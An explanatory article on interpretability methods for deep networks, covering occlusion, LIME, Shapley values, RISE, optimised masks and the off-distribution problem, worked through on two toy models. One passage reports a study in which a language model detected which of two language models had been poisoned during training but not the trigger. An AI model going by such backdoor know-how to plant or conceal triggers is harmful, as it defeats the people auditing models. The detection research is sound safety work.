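# Perturbation, Constraint and Generative-Adversarial Methods for Probing Deep Networks

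## What probing a deep network means

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a long series of small calculations. Programmers choose the form of these calculations, and a training process sets the numbers in them using examples. Such networks recognise images, transcribe speech, read medical scans and write text, but their builders usually cannot say how a network arrives at a given answer. Probing a network means investigating this by experiment, by feeding it altered inputs, limiting what it can learn, or searching for the inputs that most strongly activate some part of it.

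### Units, weights and scores

The computing element of a network is the unit. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum. A common rule replaces negative sums with zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant k, the unit then puts out

max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + k).

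That output is the unit's activation for the given input. Units are arranged in layers. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) explains that the bottom layer receives raw data such as pixels, each later layer combines the outputs of the layer below, and the top layer produces the answer. "Deep" means only that there are several layers between the bottom and the top. AlexNet, the photograph classifier with which a University of Toronto team won a computer-vision contest in 2012, has over 60 million weights, according to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016).

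A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories. Its top layer gives each category a score, and the category with the highest score is the answer. Many classifiers rescale the scores so that they add up to one and look like probabilities. The score is more useful than the answer for probing because it can change when the answer doesn't. If covering the ears in an image of a cat lowers the "cat" score from 0.93 to 0.71, the answer is still "cat", but the ears evidently contributed to the score.

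Training sets the weights. In *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compared weights to knobs and wrote that a typical system of the time might have hundreds of millions of them. The training program measures the error between the network's scores and the desired scores, then computes a gradient, which lists for each weight how much the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this process many times over the examples.

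A gradient is a list of slopes, and one can compute slopes for things other than weights. With the weights fixed, the gradient of the "cat" score with respect to the pixels shows, for each pixel, how much the score changes when that pixel alone gets slightly brighter. Many probing methods use this gradient. Because slopes describe tiny changes, they can be a poor guide to what would happen if a whole region of the picture disappeared.

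### Why the weights do not explain the answer

Anyone who has a network's weights can repeat every multiplication that led to an answer, so nothing about the calculation is hidden. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) accepted this in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, but pointed out that neither they nor anyone they knew could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording explained the difficulty of understanding networks in terms of compression. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play, and a person who knows them understands the game. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go or for classifying photographs. By 2019, attempts to compress image classifiers had stalled at around 100,000 parameters, and the smaller networks were no more readable than the originals. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that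 the obstacle lies in the world the networks learn about. Balloons are rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and no short principle generates these facts. The code that trains a network can run to fewer than 100 lines, so they concluded that the training code is far easier to understand than the trained network.

The argument is persuasive about complete descriptions but less so about narrower questions. Even if a network as a whole has no short description, there may be a short, true answer to whether a classifier relies on the background of a photograph, or whether a higher blood pressure can ever lower a risk score. Probing methods seek such answers.

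Reading a network one unit at a time is also difficult because single units often respond to several unrelated kinds of feature, though researchers once hoped that each would stand for one recognisable thing (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Developers design the training process, and the mechanisms it produces need not be divided the way a person would have divided them.

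Recent work with large language models has reopened the question of whether anyone can read a network's weights directly. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could identify what small networks did from their raw weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated and extended the work in three days at the Alan Turing Institute in London, and their results differed sharply depending on where the network came from. Astra had written the weights of one network, which plays the video game Breakout, directly and without training, and only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. Two language models separately translated this network into ordinary code, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

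Astra recovered much less from trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in Astra's earlier experiment, including a version of Whac-A-Mole. In all three runs on that game, Astra recovered the three-by-three grid of holes from the weights and named the game. But it wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when the player whacks them with the "do nothing" action. A human can also see the grid in a simple heat map of the first layer's weights. Given two language models of 190 million weights each, one of them poisoned during training, Astra identified the poisoned one in all ten runs but never found the trigger word or what it triggered.

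Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found the same pattern with a different reader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude correctly worked out from the numbers that one network had stopped training after about three updates, but it mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. The most telling test used CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Ahmed trained a network on it and then shuffled the order of the outputs. Claude still found the four outputs that belonged together, but it then relied on class names in the standard order, which were wrong for the shuffled outputs.

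Both studies are small, with few runs per test, and language models improve quickly, so this limit may not be permanent. For now, access to a trained network's weights gives a fair idea of where in the input it is sensitive but a poor idea of what it does there, which one can learn only by running it.

### Three questions to ask of a network

Simple testing can reveal what a network relies on, as an early case shows. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a small network to steer a Humvee by letting it observe his driving. The vehicle swerved when it came to a bridge. According to Scientific American, Pomerleau found the cause only after extensive tests of the network's responses to different images. The network had been using roadside grass to find the road's direction, and there was no grass on the bridge.

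The first family of methods takes up Pomerleau's question of what changes when someone alters the input. These deliberate alterations are called perturbations. In the classic version, from 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus moved a grey square step by step across a photograph and recorded how much the activations changed at each position. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as a heat map of which regions mattered.

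In their basic form, these methods require only the ability to submit inputs and read scores, so they suit people who have no access to a network's internals. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a survey of methods for microscope images of tissue, notes that perturbation works even on vendors' closed products because it uses neither gradients nor weights. However, it can take thousands of runs to analyze a single slide. The result is usually an explanation of one answer to one input. Testing many inputs supports a claim about the model in general, but only as a sample supports a claim about a population.

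Perturbation here means changing only the network's input. Researchers also switch off units inside a network, or overwrite their activations, and observe the effects. That work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a neighbouring field, surveyed by Sharkey and colleagues, that tries to identify the steps of a network's calculation.

The second family of methods tests what a network can still do under a constraint, which limits the network's form or training so that some of its behaviour becomes readable or guaranteed. The standard motivating example comes from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, where a team compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another model consisted of readable rules, one of which was to send home patients who also had asthma. According to Nautilus,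 these patients did do well in the data, because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana, a machine-learning researcher, and colleagues concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, but in a form nobody could read.

Caruana's group later built a pneumonia model that lets doctors see how each factor counts and remove a faulty one. The American Mathematical Society's *Shedding light on AI's black boxes* (2017) objected that this approach works poorly for images and avoids the problem of opaque networks instead of solving it. Both objections are fair. A readable model does not explain a different, unreadable one, but comparing the two can still be informative. If a network that cannot combine its inputs predicts as well as one that can, then the task did not require combining them, although the unrestricted network may still do so.

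Constraint methods require control over training, so they are available to a network's developer but not to an outside auditor. Their advantage is that they describe the whole model, because a restriction built into the network's structure holds for every input. They may make the network less accurate. Nautilus reports that an insurance company chose a set of rules over a more accurate neural network because its staff could follow the rules.

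The third family reverses the experiment by searching for the input a network would respond to most. The experimenter picks a unit, such as the one that gives the "cat" score, and constructs an image that makes its activation as large as possible. This image is the unit's preferred input. In 2015 Jason Yosinski and colleagues did this to AlexNet by starting from random static and adjusting it pixel by pixel, following the gradient, until the activation stopped rising. With a rule that kept the image close to the statistics of real photographs, they got ghostly but recognisable cat faces. Without the rule, they got images that looked like pure static, which the network still labelled with maximum confidence.

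Researchers must therefore restrict the search to images that a person can interpret, and later work did so with the generator of a GAN (generative adversarial network), a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. This family of methods thus needs both gradients from the network under study and a trained generator. A preferred input describes what a unit responds to in general, so it concerns the whole model. An old worry about such pictures, which Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, described to Nautilus, is that a complex model admits many explanations and an observer may choose the one they want to be correct. Using a generator adds to this worry, because the generator contributes some of what makes the picture look sensible.

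The same generators can also explain a single answer by producing a counterfactual image, which is a version of a given photograph altered so that the classifier changes its answer. According to *Looking in the mirror* (2025), ordinary perturbation looks for what caused a decision, while a counterfactual method starts from the desired decision and looks for an input that produces it. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) adds that generated counterfactuals trade the smallest possible edit for a more plausible picture.

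The field can also be divided in other ways. Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI* described a similar division in 2017, with some researchers tinkering with inputs, some changing how systems learn, and some probing one network with another. Grün and colleagues considered only networks that were already trained, so they had no class for constraints. They put methods that trace a score back through the layers to the pixels in a separate class.

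The families also overlap more than they used to. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) deletes parts of an image, as the first family does, then fills the gap with a generative model so that the result still looks like a photograph. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) criticizes this approach for adding another opaque network to the explanation. It also reports that newer methods of this kind use diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in stages, while earlier ones used GANs.

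### Two toy models

Comparing such different methods is easier with a case in which the right answer is in plain view. Take three inputs, a, b and c, each either 1 (present) or 0 (absent), and two models that turn them into a score:

P = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.6bc

Q = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.6max(b, c)

The product bc in model P equals 1 only when b and c are both present, whereas max(b, c) in model Q equals 1 when at least one is. If b and c were two signs of a disease, P would flag patients with both signs, and Q would flag patients with at least one. The input a adds 0.2 in both models, regardless of b and c.

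| Inputs present | P without a | P with a | Q without a | Q with a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither b nor c | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Exactly one of b and c | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Both b and c | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Either model can be written as a network with a single hidden unit. For P, the unit has weights of 1 on b and c and a constant of −1. Its activation is max(0, b + c − 1), which is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, and the output is 0.1 + 0.2a plus 0.6 times the activation. For Q, the weights are −1 and the constant is 1, so the unit is active only when b and c are both missing, and the output is 0.7 + 0.2a minus 0.6 times the activation. The behaviour of a network this small can be read from its weights, but we will pretend it can't in order to see what each method would recover.

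The two models agree when every input is present (0.9) and when none is (0.1), so comparing the full input with the empty one cannot distinguish them. They differ only in the middle row of the table. Scoring the inputs one at a time does not obviously help either, since b and c play interchangeable roles within each model. P and Q differ in how b and c interact, meaning the effect the two inputs have together. A method that gives both models the same explanation misses this difference, which matters a lot to anyone relying on the score. If a smudge on the scan hides one of the two signs, only Q still raises the alarm.

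## Removing parts of the input and measuring the effect

The simplest removal experiment covers part of a photograph and checks whether a classifier still recognises what is in it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used this experiment in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find out whether a network trained on 1.3 million photographs was locating the object it named or using the surroundings. Their method, occlusion, uses the sliding grey square described earlier. They ran the network at each position of the square and recorded the score for the correct class. A map of these scores shows where covering the picture lowers them most.

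One of the test photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The network's prediction was "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects. They printed maps for only three photographs, which is enough to show that the network can do this but not how often it does.

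Many later methods elaborate on this experiment. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 removal methods, including occlusion, and found that three choices specify each one: what replaces a removed part, which model behaviour to record, and how to summarize the results. One can combine the removal step of one method with the summary step of another. In a longer version, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), they built and compared more than 60 new methods in this way.

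We divide the input into d parts, such as patches of a photograph. A mask specifies which parts to keep and which to remove, and v(S) is the model's score when only the parts in the set S remain. Most of the methods below use values of v to compute an attribution, which gives each part a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the output.

### What takes the place of a removed part

A classifier needs a value for every pixel, so removing part of an image means replacing it with something else. Zeiler and Fergus used grey, other methods black out the part or blur it, and FIDO-CA fills it in with a GAN. For tables of data, such as patient records, a common rule takes the missing values from other records and averages the resulting scores. The 2009 version of IME avoided substitutes by training a separate model for every subset of the inputs, which means 1,024 models for ten inputs.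 Its explanation therefore describes all of these models rather than just the one being studied.

Covert and colleagues argue that blurring part of an image does not fully remove it, because large, smooth objects such as mountains remain visible. Most other substitutes can produce images unlike any in the network's training data, a problem that needs separate treatment.

### Which behaviour to record

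Most removal methods record the score of one class for one input, so the result depends on which class is chosen. Given an image of several sheep, the network ResNet50 assigned some of its score to "cow". In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) mapped the "sheep" and "cow" scores separately and found that the network recognised only the white sheep and misidentified a black one as a cow.

Researchers can also measure the effect inside the network. Zeiler and Fergus tracked both the final score and the activity of one group of units near the top of their network. In a photograph of a car, these units responded most strongly to the lettering on the bodywork, but the score for the correct class depended most on the wheel. A unit's strong response to a feature is therefore poor evidence that the network's answer depends on that feature.

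Another option is to measure the model's error across a whole dataset. The permutation test, an old method of this kind, shuffles one input's values among all the records and measures how much worse the predictions become. It shows which inputs make the model accurate, whereas occlusion shows what changed one particular score, even if that score was wrong.

### Removing one part at a time

Occlusion has the plainest summary, which is the drop in score when one part goes missing. The two toy models from the previous section show how this can mislead. They were

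P = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.6bc

Q = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.6max(b, c)

and both give 0.9 when a, b and c are all present. Let removal set an input to 0. In model P, removing a lowers the score by 0.2, removing b lowers it by 0.6, and so does removing c. The drops add up to 1.4, although the score falls by only 0.8 when everything goes. P needs b and c together, so single removals count the same 0.6 twice.

In model Q the drops are 0.2, 0 and 0. Either b or c is enough to keep the score up, so removing only one of them has no effect, and occlusion makes both look unimportant. Removing both lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3. The same can happen with photographs if a classifier recognises a car from any one of its wheels and the grey square hides only one wheel at a time.

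The opposite experiment starts from an empty input and adds one part at a time. The measured effects are 0.2, 0 and 0 for P, and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 for Q. The second and third parts have an effect for P only when removed, and for Q only when added.

These failures also occur in models trained on real data. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested a procedure that removed words from product reviews one by one. It did much worse on decision trees than on a simple additive classifier, because changing a single word often had no effect on a tree's prediction.

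### LIME: fitting a simple model to many masks

The method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), removes several parts at once and uses regression to separate their effects. For a photograph it works like this:

1. Divide the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Draw a random mask by picking how many superpixels to keep and then which ones. Grey out the rest.
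3. Run the classifier on the altered picture and record the score f. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to several thousand times.
4. Give each altered picture a weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear model g, which adds up one coefficient for each superpixel present, so that the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(f − g)², is as small as possible. Allow at most K coefficients to differ from zero.

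The limit K keeps the explanation short enough to read. Finding the best K superpixels exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the coefficients for the selected superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10 to examine why Google's Inception network had labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one. They found that the network relied largely on the fretboard, which could mislead a person too.

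The coefficients LIME gives for the toy models depend on the weights in step 4. If LIME uses each of the eight possible masks once, ignoring the limit K, and each removed part multiplies a mask's weight by a factor r, then b and c each get a coefficient of 0.6/(1 + r) in P and 0.6r/(1 + r) in Q. As r approaches zero, these coefficients approach the drops from single removals. When r is a quarter, they are 0.48 in P and 0.12 in Q. When r is 1, all masks count equally and the coefficients are 0.3 in both models, so the difference disappears.

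Covert and colleagues proved a general version of this. If LIME's regression counts only masks with at most one part missing, it gives exactly the drop in score from removing each part alone. If it weights all masks equally, it gives the Banzhaf value from voting theory, which is the average score with a part present minus the average score without it. The choice of σ therefore also affects how much of the difference between a P and a Q is visible, though the person choosing it probably doesn't realise this.

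Ribeiro and colleagues noted two limits of their method. First, superpixels cannot express every reason for a model's answer. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole picture. Second, if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that fits it. One can detect this second problem by measuring how far the linear model's predictions are from the recorded scores. Unless that error is reported alongside the highlighted patches, a user cannot tell that the fit is poor.

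### Shapley values: averaging over every order

Another way to handle joint effects is to add the parts one after another, record how much the score rises at each step, and average over all possible orders. The result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it the basis of a family of explanation methods called SHAP. For part i the formula is

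φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The second bracket is the rise in score when i joins the parts in S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly those parts come before i.

For input b in the toy models there are four such sets.

| Parts already present | Share of orders | Rise in P when b joins | Rise in Q when b joins |
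|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| a | 1/6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| c | 1/6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| a and c | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0 |

In P, b raises the score by 0.6 only if c is already present, and in Q only if c is absent. Each happens in half of the orders, so the Shapley value of b is 0.3 in both models. By symmetry c also gets 0.3, and a gets 0.2 because it always adds 0.2. These values improve on single removals because they add up to 0.8, the true difference between the full and the empty input, but they don't distinguish P from Q.

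P and Q have the same Shapley values as a third model, 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.3c, in which b and c have no joint effect. If a smudge hides c, subtracting c's Shapley value from the full score of 0.9 gives a predicted score of 0.6. That is correct for the additive model, but P's score falls to 0.3 and Q's stays at 0.9. Removing one part at a time misstates the size of a joint effect, and averaging conceals that the effect exists. Some methods do give pairs of parts their own scores.

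Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. It concerns explanations that consist of a starting value plus one number for each part, and it asks for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the numbers add up to the model's actual output for the input.
- Missingness: a part absent from the original input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its number does not fall.

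Only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME, for example, can fail the first. With equal weights, its linear model predicts 0.75 for P and 1.05 for Q at the full input, where P and Q both output 0.9.

The theorem is correct, but it only identifies the best explanation among lists of separate scores. P and Q show that even the best such list can leave out what one most needs to know. The theorem also takes v as given, so it doesn't help in choosing a removal rule. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the choice of v is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based work.

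The toy models show this. Suppose that each input is present in half the data, independently of the others, and that removing an input now means substituting values drawn from the data. The Shapley values of a, b and c become 0.1, 0.225 and 0.225 for P, and 0.1, 0.075 and 0.075 for Q, so the two models no longer look alike. Since a random record already contains b or c three times out of four, learning that b is present raises the expected score of Q very little. Only the meaning of "removed" has changed, while the formula and the models are the same. You still cannot tell from either list that the effect is joint, because an additive model with different coefficients could produce either one.

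Such choices help explain why attribution methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey report an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 means that both methods rank the inputs in the same order.) They recommend that anyone who publishes an attribution state the assumptions behind it, since every method makes some.

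### Estimating Shapley values from a sample

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating v on all 2ᵈ subsets of the d parts. Twenty superpixels require 1,048,576 runs of the model, and fifty require more than a quadrillion, so in practice people estimate the values from a sample of masks.

Lundberg and Lee's estimator, KernelSHAP, starts from the observation that LIME's regression gives exact Shapley values if one changes its weights. A mask that keeps s of the d parts must get the weight

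(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ],

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts out of d. With 15 parts, a mask that keeps a single part weighs 1,716 times as much as one that keeps seven. LIME's weights favour masks that resemble the original, but these favour nearly full and nearly empty masks equally. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty mask, which forces the fitted line to pass through both scores exactly and so guarantees local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee found that fitting all the values in one regression took fewer model runs than estimating each one separately from random orders.

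KernelSHAP is still a leading method, and recent work has made it more accurate for the same number of runs. The most effective improvement is paired sampling, which pairs every mask with its opposite, the mask that keeps the parts the first one removes. For years nobody knew quite why this worked so well. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proved that it gives the same estimates as a regression that also includes a term for every pair of parts. Something similar happens in model P when we average over orders. There, b adds nothing when it comes before c and 0.6 when it comes after, so its average contribution over any order and its reverse is exactly 0.3.

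PolySHAP fits those extra terms explicitly, then converts them back to Shapley values by dividing each joint term equally among its members. For P the fit is 0.2a + 0.6bc, plus the constant, so b and c each get half of 0.6, or 0.3. For Q it is 0.2a + 0.6b + 0.6c − 0.6bc, so b and c each get 0.6 minus half of 0.6, which is also 0.3. The sign of the bc term distinguishes the two models, but the conversion discards it, so a user would need to keep the fitted formula to see the difference.

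Fitting decision trees to the sampled scores can reduce the error further. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) compared estimators using between 10 and 640 model runs for each input. With enough runs, the tree-based version's error could be several orders of magnitude lower than that of Leverage SHAP, a strong variant of KernelSHAP, though this depended on how well the trees matched the model. Greater precision brings an estimate closer to the true Shapley value, which is 0.3 for both P and Q.

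### Random masks without a regression

RISE, the method that found the misidentified sheep, is simpler than LIME or KernelSHAP. A pixel's importance is the average score over all the random masks that keep it. If Mᵢ is the i-th of N masks and E[M] is the average fraction of the picture that a mask keeps, the importance of a pixel is

(1 / (N × E[M])) × Σ f(picture × Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(pixel).

Petsiuk and colleagues did not need superpixels, but they had to design their masks carefully. Switching each pixel on or off independently would create far too many possible masks to sample, and scattered changes to single pixels can cause large, strange changes in a network's score. They therefore generated coarse masks of 7 by 7 cells, keeping each cell with probability one half, and enlarged them smoothly to slightly more than the size of the photograph. They then dimmed the photograph with a randomly placed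 crop of the enlarged mask, so that the cell boundaries fell in different places each time.

At input (1,1,1), with each part kept half the time, RISE gives a, b and c the values 0.45, 0.5 and 0.5 for P, and 0.75, 0.8 and 0.8 for Q, which are P's values plus 0.3. Heat-map software usually stretches each map to the full colour range, which makes these two maps identical. RISE is close to the Banzhaf value, as Covert and colleagues point out, but when scoring a part it ignores the masks that leave that part out, so its raw values mix the part's effect with the general level of the score.

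To compare methods, Petsiuk and colleagues removed pixels from the most to the least important according to each map and measured the area under the curve of the falling score. A smaller area means the map was better at finding the pixels that mattered. On ResNet50, RISE averaged 0.108, LIME 0.122 and a sliding square 0.142. But RISE used 8,000 model runs for each picture and LIME used 1,000, so part of RISE's advantage over LIME may come from the extra runs. Petsiuk and colleagues also acknowledged that RISE is slow and its maps can be noisy, especially when a picture contains objects of different sizes.

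### Searching for the best mask

Instead of averaging over masks, one can look for a single mask that does the most damage. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set this up as a "deletion game", in which the aim is to destroy a class's score by blurring as little of the picture as possible. The mask m gives each pixel a value from 1 (untouched) to 0 (fully blurred), and the search minimises

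λ × Σ(1 − m) + f(picture blurred according to m).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty for blurring. Gradient descent lowers the total, using the gradient of the score with respect to the mask. The goal of the reverse "preservation game" is to find the smallest region that keeps the score high.

This summary does separate the toy models. If each part is either kept or removed and λ is 0.25, the optimal deletion in P removes either b or c alone, because losing either one destroys their joint effect. In Q, it has to remove both. The preservation game does the opposite, keeping both in P and only one in Q. But a person who sees only one answer can still be misled, because in P the search may return b without c, although c matters just as much. Covert and colleagues warn of the same problem with correlated parts, where methods that select a subset tend to pick one member of the group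 and leave out the rest.

A search for a mask that lowers the network's score also tends to find patterns that fool the network without removing the object. Fong and Vedaldi's early masks had fine swirls along the rim of a cup in one photograph, and sharp marks in the sky in another where they should have covered a pole. Fong and Vedaldi countered this by optimising a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring cells, and randomly shifting the picture by a few pixels so that no solution could depend on exact positions.

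The resulting mask is an edit to a picture, so anyone can check it by making a similar edit by hand. In a picture of a plate of chocolate sauce, the mask covered the spoon, which was surprising because the picture also contained a jar full of sauce. Blurring a box around the spoon lowered the "chocolate sauce" score more than blurring one around the jar. Fong and Vedaldi then looked through some of the pictures labelled "chocolate sauce" and found that spoons seemed to be more common in them than jars. In another case, a rival method had highlighted the back bumper of a truck. Blurring the bumper raised the "truck" score from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper, if anything, counted against the answer.

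They also used their masks to test the general claim that the network relies more on animals' faces than on their feet. On 3,558 photographs from 76 classes of animal, the masks marked eyes as more important than feet in every class. This is better evidence about the network as a whole than any single heat map, because it comes from testing a hypothesis on many pictures.

### The cost in model runs

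Every value of v requires at least one run of the model, and Fumagalli and colleagues note that these runs usually take up most of the computing time. The table shows how many runs an exact answer would need and how many researchers actually used. The count for the sliding square includes only positions where the whole square is inside the picture.

| Method | Runs for an exact answer | Budget in published experiments |
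|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One for each position of the square | 441 (64-pixel square, 8-pixel steps, 224-pixel picture) |
| LIME | 2ᵈ | 1,000 to 50,000 |
| KernelSHAP | 2ᵈ | 50,000 for a handwritten digit |
| RISE | 2ᵈ | 4,000 or 8,000, depending on the network |
| Optimised mask | Up to 2ᵈ | 300 gradient steps |

In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one answer from the Inception network. For a classifier built from 1,000 decision trees, an explanation using 5,000 samples took less than three seconds on a laptop, so the running time depends mainly on the model, not the regression.

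The optimised mask takes only 300 steps, but each step needs a gradient, which requires a backward pass as well as a forward one. An outside auditor who can only submit pictures and read scores cannot compute that gradient, and so is limited to the other four methods. Of these, only occlusion can be calculated exactly, and its summary is the one that gave b and c a score of zero in model Q.

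## How networks react to inputs unlike their training data

A photograph with a grey square over half of it is an off-distribution input, unlike anything in the network's training data. If the "dog" score falls when someone greys out the dog's head, the network may have lost information it needed, or it may just respond badly to large grey squares. Removal methods attribute the whole fall to lost information, which is the main objection to them.

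Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour. Their network classified 76.68% of the intact photographs correctly but only 0.5% of the damaged ones. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the remaining pixels, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images. Petsiuk and colleagues also removed pixels without retraining, so the deletion scores that put RISE ahead of LIME could partly reflect how the network reacts to unfamiliar images.

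Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a stronger argument. They say that for one particular trained network, replacing part of the input clearly caused the drop in score, but training never taught the network how to treat the replacement. Suppose a network learns to label single words as positive or negative, and an explanation compares its score for "awful" with its score for a placeholder that marks a missing word. The placeholder never occurs in the training data for this task, so its score depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the network's random starting weights. The explanation then partly describes those factors, though its reader expects to learn what the network picked up from the data.

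More generally, a model can behave differently on inputs made for probing than on real ones.

### Choosing a replacement

One response is to fill the gap with something more natural. Covert and colleagues argue that probability theory settles what this should be. A classifier's score approximates the probability of a class given the whole input, so the score with only the parts in S present should be the probability given those parts alone. The axioms of probability then require v(S) to be an average of full-input scores over everything the missing parts could be:

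v(S) = Σ p(missing values | kept values) × f(kept values, missing values).

If a photograph shows a dog's body but the head has been removed, the average is taken over heads that fit that body, and grey squares get almost no weight. Covert and colleagues proved that each possible data distribution permits exactly one removal rule. One can therefore ask which data distribution, if any, would make a given rule correct.

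| Replacement | Data for which it is correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A constant, such as grey | Data in which every part always has that constant value | Produces flat patches that real photographs lack |
| A blur | None | Large shapes remain visible |
| Values drawn independently of what remains | Data whose parts are unrelated | Combines values that never occur together |
| Values drawn given what remains | The real data | Hard to compute |
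| Generated infill | The real data, if the generator is perfect | Depends on a second network |

Blurring has no matching data because v(S) must not depend on the removed values, and a blurred region still does.

Conditional sampling, the fourth rule, is the only one that always fits the real data, but nobody can carry it out exactly on photographs because no collection contains a thousand pictures that agree on half their pixels and differ in the rest. Generated infill is a practical approximation. Covert and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adding it to occlusion, LIME and the optimised masks of Fong and Vedaldi improved their results on many measures. *GANMEX* (2020) takes its replacement values from a GAN's counterfactual images. In a retraining test of the kind described below, its explanations did better than ones that used zeros.

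Results on text are less encouraging. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and used the network's accuracy to judge how unfamiliar the altered text was. They compared five rules for removing words. The closest to conditional sampling averaged the network's scores over words that BERT, a language model, proposed for the gaps. Accuracy under this rule was regularly more than 10 points lower than under the best rule. The two best rules were replacing words with a placeholder and stopping the network from attending to them. Good infill should not reduce accuracy that much, so BERT's proposals were probably poor when little of the sentence remained, and a weak generator can make a theoretically correct rule do worse than a crude one.

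### Credit for an input the model never uses

Even perfect conditional sampling has an odd consequence. Take a model with two inputs, u and w, each of which is 1 in half the records and 0 in the rest, and suppose that they always agree. The model outputs u and ignores w. For a record in which both are 1, the two ways of drawing missing values give these results:

| | Drawn given what remains | Drawn independently |
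|---|---|---|
| Score with neither kept | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score with u kept | 1 | 1 |
| Score with w kept | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score with both kept | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of u | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of w | 0.25 | 0 |

When only w remains, conditional sampling fills in u = 1, because u is always 1 when w = 1. So w gets half the credit, although changing it never changes the output.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, conclude that values should be drawn independently. They argue that an explanation of the model should describe what happens when one sets its inputs, and that while observing w = 1 gives information about u, setting w to 1 does not change u. They note that the SHAP software already drew values independently, but only as an approximation to the conditional rule in its theory. Other researchers then tried to improve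 the approximation, which Janzing and colleagues consider a mistake.

Independent draws also have a drawback, since they reveal that the model ignores w only by running it on u = 1 and w = 0, a record that never occurs. On real records, the models u, w and (u + w)/2 always give the same output, so the training data cannot determine which one a network comes to resemble. That may depend on the network's random starting point, which is what worries Hase and colleagues. Conditional sampling gives the same explanation for all three models, while independent draws distinguish them by how they behave on records that never occur.

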